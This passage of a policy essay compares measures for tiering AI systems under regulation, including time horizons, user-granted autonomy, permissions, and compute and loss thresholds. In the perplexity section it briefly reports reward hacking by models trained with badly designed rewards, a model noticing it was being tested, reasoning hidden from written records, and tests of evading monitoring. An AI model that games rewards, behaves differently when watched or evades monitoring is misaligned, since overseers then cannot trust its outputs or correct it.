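where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of ten hours and β equal to 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of two and a half hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of six minutes. A ministry that lets a system pay contractors cares more about the last figure. But METR (2026) warned in January that nobody can measure horizons at 99% reliability without much larger and cleaner sets of tasks.

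*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but did worse where success depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

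A time horizon measures the human labour an AI system replaces, though people often take it for the length of time the system can work alone. A model may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In one METR follow-up study, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

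METR's chart is good evidence of how fast models are improving, but its figures for individual models are too imprecise to decide which legal tier a model belongs in. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured 27 hours could then mean anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, so a rule that began at 24 hours might include or exempt the same model depending on who had timed the tasks.

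Test results may also overstate what models manage at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI had observed and 41 times what Google had.

### How much autonomy users grant

A model's autonomy depends partly on the people using it. In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead but gives it advice and preferences. An approver steps in only when the agent needs permission or gets stuck. An observer watches and can stop the agent. They treat autonomy as a design choice,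 separate from capability, so a developer can build a highly capable agent that still asks before every step.

Other schemes add more dimensions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe agents by their autonomy, how much they can affect their surroundings, the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has proposed sorting agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact.

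Actual use is hard to fit into fixed levels. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. The median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom and that existing models could already have handled more.

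Newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. On an autonomy scale based on the user's role, the same program would therefore have different levels for different users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many were evidently still watching after they stopped approving every step, so counting approvals alone would understate their supervision.

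### Permissions, tools and people affected

A list of an agent's permissions is the measure closest to an official's job description. An agent that can only read a mailbox, for example, has less power than it would if it could also send from it. Nannini and colleagues argue that a company offering an agent in Europe should begin its legal work with such a list, covering every outside action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

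More autonomous actions by AI agents are not always riskier. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Of all the actions, 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are Claude's estimates, and Anthropic couldn't see whether its customers' staff reviewed the results afterwards.

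Permissions also matter only if something enforces them. In some of the companion projects that Feng, Xiao and Shen inspected, a ban was only an instruction to the model. In a tier based on permissions, an action should count as forbidden only if the program itself blocks it.

A company with registered accounts can easily count its users, but the count treats someone asking for a soup recipe the same as someone asking whether she qualifies for a pension. It also misses people who never use the system but are affected by it, such as builders whose road bids it ranks. The most consequential use may involve very few users. Late in 2026, Anthropic had deployed its strongest model only to its own staff.

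### What the law counts, and who must comply

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider: the model's size and training data, its types of input and output, its test results, its autonomy and ability to scale, the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes wide reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. On paper, the Commission can use nearly every measure described above.

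California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses only training compute to decide which AI models it covers. A model counts as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

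An official files her own declaration and is penalized if she lies, but a model can't be fined, so these duties fall on the developer. Developers are the obvious choice to report training compute and test results, since they do the training and testing, but they know much less about the power a model acquires afterwards. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which requests from a business customer belong to the same agent, so it can't say what that agent did over a day.

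The customer that gave the agent its permissions could disclose them. The AI Act imposes separate duties on companies that build systems on top of a model and on those that use the systems. But the main duties apply only to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and have been postponed to December 2027 or later. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act without necessarily being high-risk. Ranking road bids isn't on the list, so the ministry's system would probably escape those duties, however much money depended on it.

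Developers volunteer little information to fill the gap. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 leading agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. A regulator who wanted to sort these agents into tiers would first have to require developers to provide the necessary information.

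### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by how well they predict text. Pretraining, the early stage of training, teaches a model to guess the next word or fragment of a word. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely options.

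OpenAI published its own loss figures back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits and not train past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, his reasons were that loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't run into a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and is available before the later stage of training, when some of the risks arise.

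That later stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing working code. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to using it as a limit.

One objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

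Kaplan also thinks the figure is too easy to manipulate. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining, and customers wouldn't notice because they never use the raw model. A company that wanted a low score on capability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which teaches a model to chase scores when the rewards are badly designed. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, and ratings fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Lower loss also has a drawback for anyone who wants to inspect a model's internals. The model can do more without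 writing out its reasoning, so the written record contains less of what it is doing.

Other researchers' evidence mostly favours Kaplan on the first point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Capability at a given perplexity still rose over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best open models. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

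Perplexity is even harder to compare between companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the score changes with the text a company tests on and how it splits words into fragments. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, but Claude's Epoch score was only three points higher. Perplexity could still show whether one company's models are improving faster than before, and Mowshowitz would use it that way at first.

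Pachocki and Kaplan both want limits on how fast AI advances, so they disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What remains of the compute line

Kaplan also revealed in the article that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. A developer might stay among the leaders without exceeding that figure in a single run.

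Most of these models therefore fall below the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained one model above that threshold, but the law requires a report on release only for models above it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover any models between the two. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

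David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden small developers and help their richer rivals. He estimated that the leading models use about a hundred times that amount, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His estimate looks wrong for Anthropic, whose leading models mostly used less than ten times the proposed amount. His concern about small developers is reasonable, but a revenue threshold like California's would address that concern without exempting any large company's models.

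Lowering the compute threshold is mainly a temporary fix. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a tenfold cut would restore the rule's original coverage for about two years. Compute is still worth keeping as an easy first filter, much as salary is for officials. But a rule for AI also needs an exception that covers small models in powerful roles, just as some American aides must file publicly whatever they earn.

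### Three systems in three orders

Suppose a regulator has to rank three hypothetical systems. A chip company's design assistant needs an engineer's approval for every step. A hospital's purchasing agent signs about 1,000 orders a year on its own, each for up to £50,000. A government's benefits adviser answers claimants' questions without anyone checking its replies, but has no tools and can't change a claim.

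| System | Training compute (operations) | Acts without approval? | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design assistant | 3 × 10²⁶ | No | 40 engineers |
| Purchasing agent | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes, signs orders | 300 suppliers |
| Benefits adviser | 6 × 10²⁴ | Answers only | 20 million claimants |

The design assistant ranks first in compute, the purchasing agent second and the benefits adviser last. The order is reversed for reach. The purchasing agent ranks first in autonomy, followed by the adviser and then the design assistant. California's compute threshold would cover only the design assistant. The EU's would also cover the purchasing agent but not the adviser, although the adviser talks to more people than the other two combined. The Act's test of 10,000 business users would also miss the adviser, because the government is a single business user.

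The design assistant is probably the most capable of the three and has the least authority. If the company let the assistant send finished designs straight to the factory, it would go from the least autonomous system to perhaps the most powerful, without any change in its compute or test scores. A regulator who looked only at the model would miss this. The regulator could reassess an AI system's tier whenever it gets new authority, much as nomination triggers an official's disclosure. The chip company would have to report the change, since the model's developer might never hear of it.

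### One copy and all the copies

The ranking also depends on whether the regulator considers one running copy or all of them. One copy of the purchasing agent can waste £50,000 on a bad order, while one conversation with the benefits adviser might cost a claimant £500. But if the adviser wrongly tells 1% of its 20 million claimants that they don't qualify for a £500 payment, they lose £100 million in total, twice the most the purchasing agent can spend in a year.

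Human clerks would make different mistakes from one another, so a claimant who got bad advice from one might get good advice from the next, but copies of one model tend to repeat the same error. A regulator should therefore use the power of a single copy to decide what that copy may do without approval, and the power of all copies together to decide how thoroughly to inspect the model they share.

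Cooperating copies of an AI system are harder to measure than a single copy. A laboratory can run thousands of copies on its own research, and their joint effect depends on how well they divide the work and how much their human colleagues still do. A single copy's time horizon doesn't include this joint effect. METR tried to measure it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the assessment claims that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

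Anthropic gave METR unusual access but had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. To avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers are in the position of someone who knows that an ethics officer has examined a minister's shares but can't see the list. This kind of confidential review is often enough for a contract officer, but it is less reassuring for a company that may be speeding up the development of the most powerful AI systems ever built.
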